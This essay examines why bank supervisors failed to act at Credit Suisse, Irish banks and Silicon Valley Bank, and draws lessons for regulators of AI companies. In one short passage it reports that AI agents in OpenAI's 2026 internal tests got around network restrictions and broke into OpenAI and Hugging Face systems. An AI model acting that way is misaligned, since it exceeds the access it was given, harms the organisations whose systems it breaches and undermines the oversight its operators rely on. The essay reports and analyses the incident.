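# Why financial supervisors failed to act and what AI safety regulators should expect

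## How bank supervision works and how its failures are investigated

In bank supervision, public officials continuously oversee individual banks. They can read a bank's confidential records and decide how to respond to what they find. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. When a large bank collapses, an official inquiry usually examines the supervisors as well as the bankers. These inquiries have repeatedly found that supervisors had the relevant information and the power to act, but did not act in time. Governments are now working out how to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models, and bank supervision is one of the older precedents for sending officials into private firms to look for risks that outsiders cannot see.

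### How a bank fails

A bank takes deposits and uses most of the money to make loans or buy bonds. Suppose a bank holds $100 of loans and bonds, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 of its shareholders' money. The $8 is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 of the loans, the shareholders absorb the loss. If they fail to repay $10, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

Liquidity, which is separate from capital, means cash and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash without taking a loss. Almost no bank could repay all its depositors on one day, because its borrowers have years to repay their loans. A run can therefore cause a bank to fail even if its loans are sound. Shortages of liquidity and capital also worsen each other, since a bank that has to sell assets quickly gets poor prices and loses capital.

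Deposit insurance affects which depositors have a reason to pull their money out of a risky bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees each depositor's money up to $250,000 per bank. Depositors below that limit have little reason to find out whether their bank is risky or to leave if it is, so the bank can take more risk and still fund itself cheaply. Economists call this moral hazard. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes that moral hazard also comes from the central bank's emergency loans and from the belief that the government will rescue the very largest banks.

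Uninsured depositors can lose money if a bank fails, and they held about 45% of US deposits at the end of 2022. But they can study only the bank's published balance sheet, which might show that a fifth of its assets are commercial property loans without showing how carefully the bank made them. These depositors tend to react late and all at once, in a run. The damage also spreads beyond the bank's shareholders and creditors, because depositors pull money from banks that look similar, and sound businesses lose their source of credit.

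### Why rules are not enough

Regulation means setting and enforcing general rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets. In his 2024 speech *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Michael Hsu, then acting head of one of the US agencies, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Tarullo explains why banking needs supervision as well as regulation.

Society wants to limit the risk that a bank will fail, but nobody can measure that risk directly, so no agency could check whether a bank met a rule capping it at 1%. Regulators instead set limits on proxies they can observe, chiefly capital and liquidity. The main capital rules give each type of asset a risk weight and require banks to hold more capital against assets with higher weights.

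Banks respond by moving toward business where the stand-in understates the real risk. Tarullo's example is the line of credit, a promise to lend on demand. Under the first international capital rules, a line of up to one year had a weight of zero and a longer one a weight of 50%. Banks then wrote many lines that lasted just under a year. Regulators had presumably set the zero weight expecting a mixture of short and long lines, so the risk in that category rose while every bank stayed within the rules. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo now hears that some banks offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report such lines to regulators, so an official has to be inside the bank to spot them.

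The same gap can appear wherever a rule depends on the bank being competent. For example, the risk weight on a mortgage is based on the assumption that the bank checked whether the borrower could pay. The gap can also appear quickly, because a bank can move its money into a new kind of lending almost at will, while a manufacturer needs time to retool.

Tarullo concludes that the supervisor's job is to protect the level of safety that the rules were meant to deliver. This is his own proposal; Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Until the first binding capital rule in 1985, supervisors' case-by-case judgment was in effect the standard. Since then the rules have set most of the standard, and nobody has settled how much more supervisors should add. This vagueness matters when reading inquiries into bank failures, because it lets critics trace almost any failure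 at least partly to supervision. The three large banks that failed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, appear, with one possible exception, to have complied with their capital and other requirements for most of the period that reviewers examined.

Unlike ordinary law enforcement, supervision also doesn't depend on complaints. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) contrast US employment discrimination law, where the responsible commission acts almost entirely on complaints, with lending discrimination law, where examiners routinely inspect lenders even without suspicion. From 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, Black and colleagues concluded that these examinations were the main driver of lenders' compliance work. The interviews did not measure outcomes, but they suggest that firms respond to inspection.

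### The agencies and their ladder of powers

Three federal agencies supervise banks. Banks with a national charter come under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises the remaining insured state-chartered banks. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, lists 941 institutions under the OCC, 705 under the Federal Reserve and 2,908 under the FDIC. Examiners must visit each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Dedicated teams supervise the large banks all year.

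When examiners find a problem, they can respond with increasingly severe measures. The steps below come from the OCC's manual *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026). The other two agencies have similar steps, some with different names.

The mildest feedback an examiner can give a bank is a suggestion, which the OCC calls a supervisory observation. The examiner must make clear that the bank need not act on it.

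The next step is the matter requiring attention, a written notice that the bank must correct a problem, with no immediate penalty. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed its use in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may now issue one only if the bank has broken a banking-related law, or if it has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or cost the insurance fund money. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The bank failures of 2023 and earlier happened under looser standards for issuing these notices, and in 2024 GAO still listed the OCC as using them even for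 minor concerns.

Examiners can also lower the bank's rating. The CAMELS system scores capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners also give an overall score, which they set by judgment rather than by averaging. A poor rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and requires it to seek approval before changing its directors or senior managers. Under the Federal Reserve guidance that GAO described, an overall 3 generally led to an informal agreement and a 4 or 5 to a formal order. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the agencies' joint body, announced the first comprehensive revision of the system in 30 years on 4 December 2026. The revision keeps the basic structure but ties the scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition.

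If the bank still does not correct the problem, the OCC will usually seek a memorandum of understanding, a set of written commitments that courts cannot enforce. The more severe step is a formal enforcement action, typically a cease-and-desist order. A federal court can enforce the order, and the bank can be fined for breaching it. The legal threshold for an order is also higher than for a matter requiring attention. If the order rests on an unsafe practice that has not yet done damage, harm must be likely, not just something examiners could reasonably expect.

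Agencies can act against people as well as banks. They can remove managers who have broken the law or engaged in unsafe practices, and the OCC's *Enforcement Action Types* lists orders that bar a person from the affairs of any insured bank. As a final step, the OCC can close a bank by putting it into receivership. It can do so when the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of assets or less, or on several other grounds, including a wilful breach of a cease-and-desist order.

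The intermediate enforcement powers are fairly recent. In the nineteenth century the OCC could do little to a bank that broke the law except close it, and it often held back because closure might leave a district without credit. Congress authorized cease-and-desist orders and the removal of bank officials in 1966, and fines in 1978. Since then, supervisors have seldom been able to claim that their only option was too drastic to use.

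Bank supervisors escalate slowly as a matter of policy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) instructs its staff to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and to give banks a chance to fix a problem before each escalation. It aims to present a proposed enforcement action to a bank within 180 days of the start of the examination or other review that justified it. The OCC also reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time, and acknowledges that step-by-step escalation may be wrong when a bank is close to failing. Supervisors must use their judgment at nearly every step to decide how fast to escalate.

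Almost all of this happens in secret. Cease-and-desist orders are generally public, but ratings, matters requiring attention and memorandums of understanding are confidential, and the OCC forbids a bank to reveal an unpublished informal action except where its rules permit. A bank can therefore accumulate years of warnings without its depositors, shareholders or most legislators knowing. Hsu pointed out that secrecy also hides successes. US banks came through largely unharmed when the crypto market lost $2 trillion of value in 2022, which he credited to years of supervision rather than luck. He may well be right, but he was running the OCC at the time, and outsiders have no records against which to check his claim.

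### Post-mortems

Part of the supervisory record becomes public after a bank fails. Since 1991, the inspector general of the responsible agency, an internal watchdog with access to confidential papers and staff, has had to review any failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. According to a 1995 GAO report, the inspector general must determine why the bank's problems led to the loss and recommend ways to prevent another. The threshold was then essentially $25 million and is now $50 million. Recent losses have been far larger. The FDIC inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) puts them at $2.4 billion for Signature Bank and $15.6 billion for First Republic Bank. However, the requirement depends on the size of the loss, not the quality of supervision. It did not apply to Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, which cost the fund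 nothing in 2008 because JPMorgan Chase took over its deposits.

Agencies also review themselves. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each did so within months of the 2023 bank failures. The Federal Reserve also released many of its original supervisory letters to Silicon Valley Bank, so outsiders could check the official account against documents from the time. The FDIC released nothing comparable.

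An agency that investigates its own failure has a conflict of interest, and replacing the person in charge does not necessarily remove it. The Federal Reserve produced its 114-page report under Michael Barr, who had led its supervision since the summer before the failure. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had complained in 2023 that the internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). After succeeding Barr, she commissioned an outside firm to conduct a new review. In introducing that review, the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve now describes the Barr report as expedited and limited in scope. Senators object that Bowman has a conflict of interest too. In a February letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, they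 noted that she had voted for the earlier deregulation that several government reviews blamed for the failures, and raised concerns that the new review was designed to shift blame. A second letter, from June, questioned the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of that deregulation.

Legislatures also run inquiries. Congress set up a commission on the 2008 crisis, which reported in 2011. A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision" two months after the first failures of 2023, well before any inspector general had reported. GAO's work for Congress is more methodical. For its November 2024 report, it examined files on 60 banks and interviewed 109 examiners. It chose banks with many open concerns, including some that had not failed, and cautions that the sample is not representative.

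Most post-mortems have no such comparison, and this limits them more than any partisanship does. An inquiry begins after a bank fails. If supervisors left the same warning unaddressed at a hundred banks and three of them collapsed, reviewers would write three damning reports and nobody would study the other ninety-seven. Studying only failed banks therefore can't show how often waiting ends badly. Post-mortems also underrepresent big banks, because governments tend to rescue them. Tarullo observes that inspectors general have overwhelmingly studied small banks, and that the 2023 reviews gave the public essentially its first look at how agencies supervise larger ones.

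Hindsight distorts some findings more than others. A dated notice about a bank's liquidity proves that an examiner had seen a problem, whatever happened afterwards. The claim that any sensible official would have acted on it is much weaker, because a choice that was hard at the time looks foolish to a reader who knows the outcome. Reviewers can also go through a long list of warnings and pick the few that match the reason the bank failed.

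The six official reports on the three 2023 failures make it hard to tell why supervisors held back. Tarullo found very little in them about what supervisors said to one another, and no transcripts exist even of the formal meetings. Often he could not determine whether an examiner had raised a concern and lost the argument or had never raised it. He adds that reviewers may choose their facts to shield particular people or offices from criticism, or conceivably to direct criticism at them.

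Statistical studies of large samples of banks avoid some of these problems. Tarullo judges that, taken together, they suggest supervision has made banks safer. Most are by researchers affiliated with the agencies, who can see the confidential ratings. But they do not show whether supervision is strong enough to catch serious weaknesses at banks that obey the rules. Tarullo thinks the failure of three of the country's 30 largest banks within weeks suggests it is not. The three failures are not independent tests, though, because by his account First Republic looks like a victim of the panic that the other two had started and might otherwise have survived.

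## What it means for a supervisor to know and not act

After a bank fails, critics often say that its supervisor knew of the danger, which can mean several things. An examiner may have filed an alarming figure without realising that it was alarming, a mistake that better training might have prevented. Or a senior official may have seen the danger clearly but had no legal way to stop it, which only a new law could have changed.

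Knowing inaction is a narrower charge. Four things have to be true together:

1. The supervisor had the relevant information.
2. It understood how serious the problem was.
3. It had a power that it could realistically use.
4. It did not use that power in time.

A supervisor is an organisation, so it knows about a problem only once the information has reached someone who could authorise a response. If a warning never leaves a junior examiner's notes, the agency has a communication problem. A power is usable if it would probably survive a court challenge and using it would not obviously do more harm than the problem. By that standard, the nineteenth-century OCC often had no usable power, because it could threaten banks with little except closure. Acting "in time" means acting while the measure could still change the outcome, judged on what officials knew at that point.

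*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of AI companies, gives a similar list. It argues that the technical ability to stop an AI system protects nobody unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use it. The definition of knowing inaction leaves out independence because a supervisor that depends heavily on the industry can still know about a problem and have the power to fix it. That dependence may explain why it did nothing.

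### Four situations that look similar

Sometimes the supervisor does not see the problem. A bank may keep a risk off its reports, as with the informal promises to lend that Tarullo describes.

Sometimes officials see the evidence but miss what it means. A recent example comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

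A supervisor may also understand the problem but lack the power to act. This is a common defence after a failure, and it is hard to assess when the agency never tried to use the powers it had, because a court might have upheld their use.

Knowing inaction is hardest to distinguish from justified delay. Suppose a bank is close to raising new capital and a public order would scare off the investors. A supervisor that holds back for a month has the information, the understanding and the power to act, but an outsider sees only that it did nothing. The delay is justified if officials had a reason at the time that still looks sound when judged without hindsight. Reasonable people can disagree about this even with all the documents, because nobody has settled how safe supervision should make banks.

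### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two large global banks. In October 2022 its customers began withdrawing huge sums, and on 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. Credit Suisse's supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), had been inspecting it intensively for years.

FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) leaves little doubt that the supervisor had information about the problems at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of which it rated high-risk or critical. Since 2012 it had also opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges, and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals.

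FINMA also understood much of what it found. In 2021 the bank suffered two scandals involving the finance firm Greensill and the investment firm Archegos. FINMA then wrote to the bank's chair that it doubted that the current management could run the bank in difficult situations. In summer 2022 it told the bank to prepare for an emergency, including by selling parts of the business.

FINMA (2023) maintained that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". It could not fine banks, and it could publish the results of enforcement proceedings only in exceptional cases. It also had no senior managers regime, a system used in Britain that makes a named executive answerable for each area of a bank. FINMA (2024) added that, unlike its foreign peers, it had been unable to intervene early. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ also described FINMA's powers as among the weakest in the Western world.

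Credit Suisse awarded more than CHF 33 billion in variable pay over ten years in which it lost money overall. FINMA's guidance called for sharp cuts in bad years, but it let banks depart from this if they disclosed and explained their reasons. FINMA objected repeatedly and won some reductions. For 2022, the bank cut its planned variable pay from CHF 1.75 billion to CHF 1.0 billion. FINMA never tried to force larger cuts through the courts because it thought it would probably lose. That may have been a sensible legal judgment, but it means FINMA had not exhausted every option.

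FINMA's report weakens the claim in another way. It lists powers that FINMA used, including extra capital requirements and bans on new business that would make the investment bank riskier. FINMA promised to impose extra capital requirements "even more systematically" in future, but was unsure whether this would need a change in the rules or only in its own practice. If a change in practice is enough, FINMA already had the power to do this.

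Switzerland's parliament set up its own inquiry, which held 79 hearings and analysed more than 30,000 pages. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) confirms that FINMA was active and reports that it usually gave the bank its instructions in an annual assessment letter. FINMA had to repeat some of these demands for several years, yet it very rarely turned them into formal rulings. The committee wants FINMA to use formal rulings for such demands, partly because rulings are easier to enforce and partly because they give the bank proper legal protection.

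Those who run a Swiss bank must offer a guarantee of proper business conduct, and FINMA can withdraw its recognition of that guarantee. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) also found it regrettable that FINMA never did so at Credit Suisse. The commentator Monika Roth is harsher in *Has FINMA Lost Its Way?*. She points out that in 2008 FINMA's predecessor told Marcel Ospel, then the chair of UBS, in a conversation that he had to go. She argues that FINMA should have done the same at Credit Suisse long before the end.

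FINMA says that to act against a manager, it must prove that this particular person culpably caused a serious breach. This was difficult at a bank where numerous committees blurred who had decided what. FINMA opened proceedings against eight managers. It dropped three cases when the managers gave up senior posts in regulated finance for life, and the other five were still open when it reported. By the end of 2022, 11 of the 13 executive board members were new, but much of that turnover came after the 2021 scandals, even though FINMA had been reprimanding the bank for withholding information since 2014.

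The committee blamed the bank's management for the crisis and found no misconduct by the authorities that had caused it. Its president, Isabelle Chassot, saw no "blatant failure" by FINMA but thought it could have been more forceful, according to The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK* (2024). In The Swiss Times' *Bern business law professor ruffles PUK report on CS*, a law professor named Kunz called the report almost a whitewash of the authorities. The business federation economiesuisse read the same report as proof that the rules were adequate and that FINMA had not made full use of its tools. That reading suits businesses that want to avoid stricter rules, but the missing rulings and the unused power over managers do support the claim about FINMA.

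### The capital relief of 2017

The strongest evidence against FINMA concerns a concession it granted to the bank. The group's parent bank owned large subsidiaries in the United States and Britain. If a subsidiary lost value, the parent might have to record a loss, which would reduce its capital. Suppose two subsidiaries were on its books at CHF 10 billion each, but one was worth 14 billion and the other 6 billion. If they are valued together, their total value matches the 20 billion on the books, so the parent records no loss. If they are valued separately, the parent records a loss of 4 billion on the weaker one and cannot offset it with the gain on the stronger one.

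New accounting rules required Credit Suisse to value its subsidiaries separately by January 2020. In 2017 FINMA allowed the bank to keep valuing them together when it calculated the parent's capital. Officials called this concession the regulatory filter.

FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it was worth CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019. The economist Urs Birchler, who calculated the effect for the inquiry, found in *Auswirkungen des regulatorischen Filters auf die Credit Suisse* (2024) that without the filter the parent's capital ratio would have been three percentage points lower at the end of 2019 and later five points lower. By the third quarter of 2022, the parent reported a ratio of 9.7%, but without the filter it was 5%, well below the legal minimum.

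FINMA has several defences. It granted the filter as part of a package that also raised the parent's capital requirements over time. It told the Parliamentary Investigation Committee that Credit Suisse would accept the package only with the filter, but the committee found no evidence of this. FINMA also made the bank publish its capital figures every quarter, though the committee thought outsiders could hardly have understood how the bank reported the filter. And it hired outside experts to check the valuations, then reduced the values the bank could count. The committee concluded that the filter was lawful but inappropriate, and that it hid the parent's true condition.

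FINMA had the power to withdraw the filter, since it had created it by its own ruling and had already replaced an earlier ruling on the same subject. It could also have acted earlier, because from the end of 2019 it could see that the filter was almost twice the expected size. Without the filter, the parent would have missed its requirements only marginally in 2021, but by a wide margin in 2022. Withdrawing it in 2020 or 2021 would therefore have been uncomfortable but manageable, whereas withdrawing it in autumn 2022 would have exposed a badly undercapitalised bank during a run. The pandemic was a reason for caution in 2020. It is less clear that FINMA understood the filter's effect, because the committee found that it had designed the filter incorrectly in several respects and had not properly assessed its impact.

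### Anglo Irish Bank and its peers

Ireland's banks collapsed because of property lending. Anglo Irish Bank, which lent heavily to property developers, was the worst case. The government nationalised it in January 2009 and eventually put about €29 billion into it. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the central bank after the crisis began, reviewed the authorities' conduct in *The Irish Banking Crisis* (2010). Peter Nyberg, a former Finnish finance official, led a commission that examined both the banks and the authorities in *Misjudging Risk* (2011).

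Ireland's Financial Regulator, which was part of the central bank, had plenty of evidence that lending was too concentrated. Under its guidelines, a bank should not lend more than twice its own funds to a single sector, or two and a half times its own funds to closely related sectors. Honohan found that several banks exceeded these limits and that the regulator let them. In late 2007 the regulator's examiners also reviewed loans to some of the biggest developers and found weaknesses in how banks had checked the borrowers' wealth.

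The regulator mostly responded with letters and meetings. It set broad principles and trusted each bank's board to follow them, so when examiners found a problem, they asked the bank to fix it and often accepted a promise that it would. Honohan judged this approach too deferential and not persistent enough. He also thought officials were reluctant to spoil a popular boom.

The regulator had enough power to act. It could impose conditions on a bank's licence, demand more capital and, from 2004, levy fines. It did raise capital requirements on some risky property loans in 2006 and 2007, but Honohan considered these steps too small and too late. In the years before the crash, it did not fine any bank over the soundness of its lending. Nyberg concluded that the main problem was a lack of scepticism and of willingness to confront the banks.

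Officials did not grasp how much the banks stood to lose. They concentrated on whether banks had proper procedures and rarely estimated the damage from a severe fall in property prices. Their stress tests were reassuring, and they expected a soft landing. Even in 2008 they thought the main danger was that banks would run short of cash, although several were heading for insolvency. Nyberg attributed much of this to herding and groupthink among both the authorities and the banks.

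Ireland is therefore only partly a case of knowing inaction. The regulator knew that banks were breaking its lending limits, and it could have enforced them. It did not know that the banking system was close to ruin. Officials who had the loan data and never analyzed it deserve blame for their ignorance, but somebody still has to teach the next group of officials to do that analysis.

### Why the diagnosis matters

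Each case looks different once it is split into the problems that supervisors actually faced.

| Problem | Had the information? | Understood it? | Had a usable power? | Failed to use it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse: scandals and weak risk control | Yes | Yes, by 2021 at the latest | Partly: formal rulings and power over managers, but no fines | Probably |
| Credit Suisse: the 2017 capital relief | Yes, from the end of 2019 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
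| Ireland: breaches of lending limits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland: looming insolvency | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes, because officials misjudged the danger |

A supervisor that did not see a problem needs more data, one that misread it needs more expertise, and one that lacked a usable power needs new law. A supervisor that understood the problem and could have acted but did not needs a different remedy, such as stronger incentives to act or rules that leave officials less choice.

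Choosing the wrong remedy can waste years. More inspections would have done little for FINMA, which had already identified 382 points on which it wanted the bank to act. The power to fine is more promising, but Ireland's regulator had that power and did not use it against the banks when it mattered. An agency that sends letters instead of making formal rulings may well avoid imposing fines too.

Swiss reform has nevertheless concentrated on new powers and higher capital requirements. In December 2024 the Federal Council (2024) responded to the inquiry by saying that the findings largely confirmed the measures it had already planned. In April 2025 it was still undecided whether UBS would face tighter control (Wenger, 2025, *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle?*). In June the government set out a package that would let FINMA fine banks, give it more scope to intervene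 early and make senior managers personally accountable. Those powers required new legislation. The parliamentary committee also recommended restricting any future relief from capital and liquidity requirements, which would leave FINMA less room to repeat its 2017 concession, even under strong pressure from a bank.

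## Silicon Valley Bank: what supervisors knew and when they acted

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the venture capital firms that fund them. It failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Because the Federal Reserve published many of its letters to the bank, outsiders can follow the supervision almost month by month. Most of the dates below come from Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve, published seven weeks after the failure, and the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*, published in September 2023.

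### 2019 to 2021: fast growth and good ratings

While interest rates were low, technology companies raised large sums from investors and left much of the cash at SVB. The bank's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. Most deposits were in accounts far above the insurance limit, and 94% of them were uninsured at the end of 2022.

SVB put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond yielding 1.5% and market rates then rise to 4%, a buyer would pay only about $80 for the bond. The bank still gets its $100 back if it can wait ten years, but it may have to sell at $80 if its depositors leave. SVB labelled most of its bonds "held to maturity", an accounting category that keeps such losses out of a bank's reported capital. About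 65% of the bonds in that category would not mature for more than five years.

Supervisors had noticed problems with both SVB's funding and its management of interest rate risk. A March 2019 report on a joint examination led by California's state regulator warned that the bank's funding was concentrated and could be withdrawn at short notice. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2020 and 2021, examiners found weaknesses in how it managed that risk, but they raised them only as advisories or spoken observations, the mildest feedback available.

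SVB kept good ratings in all three full examinations reported between March 2019 and May 2021, receiving a 2 overall and a 1, the best possible score, for liquidity. One reason was that supervisors of mid-sized banks commonly looked at a poor measure of funding, "core" deposits as a share of assets, which leaves out brokered deposits and large fixed-term ones. SVB's big uninsured accounts counted as core, so its funding looked stable. SVB's management rating also stayed at 2, although examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's risk management. Barr's reviewers found no evidence that anyone had discussed lowering that rating.

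Supervisors also gave SVB less attention as it grew. The Federal Reserve groups banks by size, and until early 2021 a team of about eight people supervised SVB as a regional bank. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In February 2021 SVB moved into the large-bank group, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the regional arm responsible for it, set up a new team that grew to 20 people. The inspector general found that the large-bank side had been slow to staff this team and that the old and new supervisors had worked together poorly.

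### November 2021 to July 2022: warnings without a downgrade

The new team began its first liquidity examination in August 2021. On 2 November it sent SVB six findings about basic weaknesses. For example, SVB's stress tests grouped together depositors who might behave very differently, and the bank had not properly tested its emergency funding plan. The Federal Reserve classifies its findings as "matters requiring attention" or, when they are more urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention".

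Supervisors did not change the liquidity rating. They had rated SVB's parent company satisfactory in July, and staff questioned whether they could reasonably change their minds so soon. The next downgrade came more than nine months later.

Interest rates started to rise in March 2022. In April SVB's own model showed that the bank was over its limit for interest rate risk. Management responded by changing the model to assume that deposits would stay longer. Long-lasting deposits offset long-term bonds in this kind of calculation, so the measured risk fell even though the bonds and the depositors were the same. During 2022 SVB also removed its hedges, contracts that would have gained value as rates rose, because it expected rates to fall. The inspector general considered this a significant error and a red flag for supervisors.

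On 31 May supervisors issued three more findings, this time about governance, and told SVB that its risk-management programme was "not effective", but they still had not lowered any rating.

In July 2022 SVB became subject to stricter liquidity rules for large banks. These required it to estimate how much cash would leave in a crisis and to hold enough liquid assets to cover it. SVB repeatedly failed its own test. It slowly arranged some extra funding. It also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the shortfall.

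Supervisors knew about the shortfall but accepted SVB's description of it as "operational". Barr's reviewers concluded that SVB had broken a binding regulation and that supervisors should have issued a matter requiring immediate attention. This was probably the supervisors' clearest missed opportunity, because the bank's own figures showed the breach and supervisors could have acted on it without predicting a run or winning an argument about prudent banking.

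### August 2022 to March 2023: an agreement that never arrived

On 17 August 2022 supervisors downgraded SVB's overall and management ratings from 2 to 3 and its liquidity rating from 1 to 2. The assessment had begun on 7 September 2021 and took more than 11 months. Officials in Washington had given the team an extra six months to rate the parent company under the large-bank system. SVB's liquidity was still rated satisfactory, although the bank had started failing its stress test a month earlier.

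Supervisors spent more than seven months working on a memorandum of understanding, the informal agreement that usually follows an overall rating of 3. It covered the board, risk management, liquidity, information technology and internal audit. The draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day SVB closed, and the bank never received it.

In 2021 staff had told SVB to expect an earlier agreement of this kind, a memorandum about information technology, but they dropped the idea because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

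In October 2022 SVB told supervisors that its interest income, which it had expected to rise with interest rates, was about to fall. On 15 November they issued a matter requiring attention because the bank's interest rate simulations were "not reliable". They also planned to lower its rating for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3, but SVB failed before they finished. By the end of the year, the bonds SVB was holding to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than their book value, an unrealized loss almost as large as the bank's entire equity of $15.5 billion.

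Supervisors then seem to have waited for a liquidity review of several large banks, which began on 3 January 2023. On 14 February, 24 days before SVB failed, staff briefed the Federal Reserve Board in Washington on the effects of rising rates and named the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. On the morning of 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank. At the time, SVB had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

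### Weaker rules or a cautious culture?

Barr listed the bank's board and managers first among the causes. He also blamed the Federal Reserve's policy after 2018, when Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter standards. The Fed could still apply those standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets, but it chose a lighter version. It also raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which Barr said delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

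Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to hold enough liquid assets to pass a standard 30-day test. Barr's reviewers estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower, because those rules counted losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell. It would also have faced an official stress test before 2024.

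No liquidity rule is meant to let a bank survive losing 85% of its deposits in two days. The older rules would have helped mainly by forcing SVB to change course earlier. Even that is uncertain because, as the reviewers acknowledged, SVB might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid those rules.

Barr also blamed a change in attitude. Staff repeatedly told his reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it. Staff gathered more evidence before acting, and in some cases did not act.

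Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, has promoted a different explanation. On 18 September 2026 she announced the initial findings of a review she had commissioned from the consulting firm Starling. Liezel Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion". Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong, and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the requirement to tailor rules to a bank's size had not caused the delays. She also cleared Randal Quarles, who designed the changes that Barr criticised, noting that he had left the post in October 2021, before SVB's weaknesses became most apparent.

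The point about Quarles is weak because his rules remained in force after he left, and SVB had already spent its fastest-growing years under lighter supervision. Staff could also have kept the habits they formed under him.

Starling has better evidence that the culture of caution predates 2018. Bankregblog points out in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that Barr acknowledged in his review that these criticisms were not new. A report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis had already criticized "excessive risk aversion and deference from supervisors" and delays caused by the search for consensus. The policies of 2018 can't have created that culture, but they may well have made it worse. Barr listed the consensus-driven process among the causes, and said the root cause of the delays was hard to establish.

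A third explanation is that supervisors focused on the wrong things. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors had been "plenty assertive" but had concentrated on compliance processes, governance and immaterial risks. The inspector general's list of examinations supports this. Between 2018 and SVB's failure, supervisors started seven examinations of information technology, six of money-laundering and sanctions controls, two of liquidity and none specifically of interest rate risk. The full examinations also covered liquidity and interest rates, but only among other subjects.

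Bowman has since moved closer to this view. In October she said that SVB had received 54 matters requiring attention or immediate attention since 2019, none of which required it to address its core financial risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). In November she said that supervisors had criticised how SVB measured interest rate risk but never told it to reduce that risk or shorten the maturities of its bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026). This fits the earlier letters, which asked for better stress tests, plans and models, most of which a bank could have provided without selling any bonds.

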